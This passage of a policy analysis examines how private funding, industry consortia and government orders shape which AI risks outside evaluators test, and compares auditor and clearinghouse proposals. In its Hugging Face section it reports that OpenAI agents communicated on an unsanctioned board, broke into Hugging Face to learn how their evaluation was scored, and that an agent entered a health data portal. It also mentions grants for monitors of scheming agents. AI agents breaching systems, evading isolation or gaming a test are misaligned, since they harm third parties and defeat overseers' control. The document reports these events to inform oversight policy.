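The best-documented private funding comes from the AI Safety Fund. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* puts the fund's total at more than $10 million since October 2023, about as much as CAISI could spend in one year. The donors include the Forum's founders (Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI), charitable foundations and the investor Jaan Tallinn.

The Meridian Institute, an outside organisation, ran the fund at first. Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and since then the Forum, an industry consortium, has directly managed the fund, which is supposed to support independent tests of products made by the Forum's members.

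Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* explains that the fund would pay only for research on models that developers had already deployed. This avoids giving outsiders access to unreleased models, but it rules out tests that could influence whether a model is released.

Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* (December 2025) lists the projects of 11 grantees, which together received more than $5 million, or about $450,000 each on average. The California Institute of Technology and the company Faculty AI worked on biological threats. Morgan State University and the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign studied cybersecurity. Apollo Research received money to build monitors for "scheming", in which an AI agent secretly pursues a goal its users don't want. Two other projects examined how groups of agents can be overseen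 or controlled.

None of the 11 titles mentions discrimination, jobs or misinformation. None mentions synthetic content, such as fake images and video, either, although the fund had invited proposals on it. The fund received more than 100 proposals. Those on synthetic content may have been weak, or the reviewers may have cared less about the subject, but the list of winners doesn't show which.

The Forum has been especially thorough in funding work on biology. Frontier Model Forum's *Grant-Making to Address AI-Bio Risk Challenges* (June 2025) describes a test of 322 questions on practical problems in virus research, many with original photographs. Another project produced about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats. The Forum and Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that works to prevent pandemics, also paid for a laboratory study in which novices attempted a multi-step biological procedure, one group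 with help from a leading AI model and the other with only the internet.

NIST's draft on measuring uplift appeared 17 months after the Forum described that experiment. Companies may well have helped establish the method NIST is now writing guidance about, through research they paid for rather than requests in a docket. NIST could also have reached the subject independently, because both it and the Forum were already worried about biological weapons.

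### Who pays the outside evaluators

Developers also pay for some of the work of organisations that check their models. For example, Stan reports that OpenAI paid for the credits METR used in its $400,000 investigation of a break-in by OpenAI's agents. METR still published an unflattering account of the agents' behaviour. But an evaluator that needs a developer's credits and access can't easily investigate a developer that refuses to provide them.

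In September 2026 the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, published an open letter on this problem, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, with more than 100 signatories. The letter asks all leading developers to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Its conditions are that evaluators control what they publish, have no other significant business with the developer and refuse any payment that depends on their findings. An evaluator could meet all of them and still depend on one developer for most of its income, because the conditions allow fixed fees.

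Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, doubts that the letter's supporters are as independent as they claim. He notes that the same people sit on several of the organisations' boards, and that many of the organisations grew with funding from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and pays close attention to catastrophic risks from AI. The head of one evaluator, Guidelight, was previously OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser and ran an AI programme at a philanthropic funder. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports similar attacks on evaluators' ties to the movement.

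People in a field this small have often worked for each other, and an evaluator's employment history doesn't make its results wrong. The criticism is more useful for explaining which risks get attention. If philanthropists who fear catastrophe trained and funded most of the evaluators, those evaluators may know much more about bioweapons than about biased hiring, without any company having asked for that outcome.

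Companies will soon hire more outside auditors. On 29 September 2026, several AI companies signed voluntary commitments with President Trump, called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later, so the companies will choose their auditors before they know all the standards.

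Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that the accord's independent assessments have a "giant loophole" and asks who will audit the auditors. Her question is reasonable, though her firm sells accredited AI assessments and would probably gain business from stricter rules on who can do them. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, similarly questions whether Anthropic's approach to independent evaluation will lead to meaningful oversight.

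### Requests and money, risk by risk

The table compares what trade associations asked for with the tests and grants that can be dated. "Unclear" marks a gap in the public record. The fund is the AI Safety Fund. Its call for proposals on cybersecurity, biosecurity and agents closed in January 2025, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*.

| Risk | Did associations ask for tests? | Public work | Private money | Order |
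|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Unclear; the agents docket excluded attacks carried out with agents | Classified benchmarks ordered in June 2026 | Grants announced in December 2025 | Grants came before the order |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Unclear; Anthropic asked for national security testing in March 2025 | DualChem, October 2026; draft SP 2400-801, November 2026 | Virology test finished in early 2025 | Virology test came before Anthropic's letter or at about the same time; NIST's draft came last |
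| Agent security | Yes: TechNet, CCIA and ACT in early 2026 | NIST asked for comments in January 2026; later spending unclear | Call closed in January 2025; grants announced that December | Private money, then NIST's questions, then the letters |
| Loss of control | Hardly; Anthropic pressed the issue more than the associations did | Unclear | Grant to Apollo Research announced in December 2025 | Grant came before Anthropic's letter on agents |
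| Discrimination | Rarely mentioned in the 2025 Action Plan letters | Unclear; the White House told NIST to delete references to diversity, equity and inclusion | None of the 11 grant titles mentions it | Nothing to compare |
| Misinformation | Unclear | A House committee backed research on the origin of digital content in June 2026 | Fund invited proposals on synthetic content; no grant title mentions it | Private call came before the House vote |
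| Labour | No; the agents docket didn't ask about it | A draft bill in Congress would monitor effects on workers | None of the 11 grant titles mentions it | Nothing to compare |

Agent security is the only risk in the table for which associations clearly asked for tests. They did so in letters answering questions that NIST published a year after the fund had closed its call for proposals. Those letters are the ones most often cited as evidence of industry's priorities, but they can't have caused the earlier spending. The associations may have asked for agent tests in some earlier docket.

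The companies may still have had influence. Anthropic and Microsoft gave money to the fund and wrote to NIST about agents, as did the Frontier Model Forum. By the time officials read their letters, some of the tests they described already had funding. A company that pays for a benchmark gives the government something it can adopt at little cost, and a centre with $10 million a year has good reason to accept it.

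The bottom rows support a weaker conclusion. Associations said little about discrimination and labour, and the fund's latest grants didn't obviously cover them. We would expect this if industry set the agenda, but also if the government and private funders were both more interested in security.

### Security priorities and ease of measurement

The government's interest in national security explains the pattern at least as well as industry's requests do. Executive Order 14409 has security agencies test hacking abilities, and they would probably have wanted those tests whatever companies wrote to NIST. The government's treatment of discrimination also changed with the president, while many of the same companies commented throughout, so their presence alone doesn't explain the shift.

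However, security can't explain all of the funding. The grants on overseeing groups of agents and the three tasks in NIST's image-analysis programme are only loosely connected to security.

Funders may also prefer risks that are easy to measure. A question about virology has a correct answer, and a computer can score hundreds of answers in minutes. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi et al., 2025) compared about 195,000 questions from widely used benchmarks with the capabilities and tendencies that concern EU regulators, and found signs of this preference. Questions about a model's tendency to make things up formed the largest group. None were about a model evading human oversight, copying itself or developing AI without human help.

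Their study covers public benchmarks as of 2025, so it misses classified tests and many that developers run privately. It also counts questions, though one expensive experiment can matter more than ten thousand of them. Still, the results help in interpreting a list of grants, because a funder that wants to fill gaps will spend little on a risk that already has plenty of tests. Academics had been writing bias benchmarks for years before the AI Safety Fund existed, so the lack of new grants on discrimination may partly reflect that earlier work.

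Ease of measurement also doesn't explain why the Forum funded its laboratory study. Recruiting novices, supervising them in a secure laboratory and sending the results to an advisory board is slow and expensive. By contrast, a researcher can test for one kind of discrimination fairly easily by giving a hiring system pairs of CVs that are identical except for the names and counting how often it prefers one group. That test wouldn't settle what fairness requires, but it would cost much less than a biology experiment.

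So difficulty probably affects which tests people write once they care about a risk, but has less effect on which risks they choose to care about. The views of security officials and philanthropists seem to influence that choice more than the comment letters do.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

A dramatic event can also change which risks get attention. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026), METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the evaluation was scored.

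This was close to the risk of misaligned objectives that Anthropic had stressed to NIST a few months earlier, since nobody had hacked the agents and OpenAI hadn't intended what they did. After July, the risk was much harder to treat as hypothetical.

The break-in can't have prompted the White House's hacking tests, which were finalised a few weeks later, because President Trump had already ordered the work in June. An earlier event is a more likely cause. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) says that in April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit software flaws better than almost any human. By May the company had limited its release. Trump's order followed within weeks, though this timing doesn't prove that Mythos caused it.

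The break-in more plausibly changed what people wanted evaluators to examine. The Federation links it to a global debate about oversight and mentions a separate incident in which an OpenAI agent got into a data portal of Australia's public health system. Over the summer, members of both parties in Congress backed legislation that could let the government shut down dangerous AI systems. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for independent evaluators to work inside AI laboratories.

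In its September letter, the AI Evaluator Forum called for outsiders to go beyond testing finished models and examine serious incidents and the companies' training, oversight and safeguards. This broader scope fits the events of July, because testing a model's answers would have missed what happened on the agents' message board. The White House accord came 11 days after the letter.

Meanwhile, in July, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published a plan for an industry-funded standards body that would test models for risks such as cyberattacks and biological threats. The chief executives of Microsoft, OpenAI and SpaceX praised it. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reports that the government was considering a similar body, modelled on the one that supervises American stockbrokers, and that Hassabis was about to visit Washington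 to lobby for his plan. Comment letters had little to do with any of this, because a handful of executives could ask to see officials directly.

Comments may have had a slower effect. The break-in created what Kingdon would call a recognised problem, and some of the available solutions had been in a docket for years. NTIA's *Financial Assurance*, part of the agency's review of the comments it received on AI accountability in 2023, lists the idea of a board to train auditors, check their qualifications and deal with conflicts of interest. The model was the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of American listed companies. NTIA combined ideas from several comments, so the passage doesn't show whether industry proposed the board.

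The break-in has also led to more promises than funding so far. CAISI's proposed budget increase dates from June, and the auditors promised under the accord will work for the companies. California passed SB 813, a law on certifying independent verifiers, but Stan reports that it gives the state until 2028 to certify them.

### A clearinghouse for evaluators

*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse*, published by the Federation of American Scientists on 28 September 2026, proposes a way to pay for outside evaluations of AI developers' safety claims without letting the developers choose their evaluators. Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh argue for this independence by pointing out that nobody relies on carmakers' own crash tests.

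Under the proposal, Congress would create a federal clearinghouse to oversee auditing firms, accredit those that meet minimum standards, provide steady funding so that new firms can enter the market, and assign auditors to audits. Companies that opted in would pay fees to support the system. A developer that wanted an audit of a new model would pay the clearinghouse, which would pick a qualified firm without a conflict of interest. The firm would have less reason to please the developer, because the developer couldn't reward it with the next contract.

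Their claim that AI safety depends "entirely" on tests by companies, or by vendors the companies select, is too strong. The Federation's own memo on Executive Order 14409 notes that CAISI has worked with OpenAI and Anthropic on standards for testing before release. But government testing is small-scale and voluntary, so the basic complaint still holds.

AI companies and their critics disagree about who should choose the auditor. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* compares several plans and finds OpenAI's the weakest on this point, because developers would hire their own auditors. Anthropic's plan would let the government block a model that outside assessors find unacceptably risky, while OpenAI's would give the government only an advisory role. Fathom isn't neutral, because it campaigns for independent verification, but the difference between the two companies' plans matters,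 and an official who heard that both support outside audits could easily miss it.

The Federation's memo on the executive order proposes a different arrangement for classified tests, which would go to federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory. These centres depend on their government sponsors for money and can accept little outside work.

| Plan | Who pays | Who does or assigns the testing |
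|---|---|---|
| White House accord | The companies | Each company hires its auditor |
| Hassabis's standards body | The industry | A board of independent technical experts, under federal oversight |
| Federation's clearinghouse | Companies that opt in | The clearinghouse assigns an accredited firm |
| Federation's research-centre plan | The Defense Department | Federally funded research centres test; the NSA director decides |

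The research-centre plan would avoid company money, but it would be expensive. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that it would cost roughly $30 million to $75 million in the first year and $20 million to $50 million a year after that, for an initial 15 to 30 evaluations annually. Even the lowest first-year figure is three times CAISI's 2026 appropriation. The estimate is rough, and the memo says the Defense Department would need to produce a proper one. The plan would also keep the order's choice of risks, since research centres that work for security agencies would test for cyberattacks rather than unfair lending.

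The clearinghouse has problems too. Joining would be voluntary, so a developer with something to hide could stay out. Neutral assignment would stop a company from picking a friendly auditor, but companies would still pay for the system, and those that joined would have some power over it because they could threaten to leave and take their fees with them. Compulsory fees would fix this, though companies would oppose them much more strongly.

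A clearinghouse also needs evaluators to assign, and Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* argues that no institution has yet evaluated the most advanced models at scale. If Bak-Coleman is right about how closely the existing evaluators are connected, choosing among them by lottery wouldn't produce much independence. The proposal includes funding for new firms to help with this, but training people and building secure facilities takes years.

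Government control could also expose the clearinghouse to political pressure. Garcia and Siegel Singh want direct federal oversight of it, but warn that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent of the president. CAISSI's staff have already been asked to report informally to a White House office. A president who disliked tests for discrimination could press the clearinghouse to leave them out of its standards. Cato Institute (2026) describes an alternative in which independent technical organisations would write the tests and a federal agency would review the most important ones. That would make it somewhat harder for politicians to influence the tests, but it could give the industry more influence over them.

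The hardest part may be choosing which risks to assess. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed outside assessment system could neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public. A completely independent auditor can still test only for the risks on its list. The Council on Foreign Relations suggests pairing organisations with different expertise, such as RAND on national security and the Center for Democracy and Technology on civil rights. Under the Federation's plan, the accreditation standards would probably determine whether both kinds of expertise were required, so companies would have good reason to comment on them.
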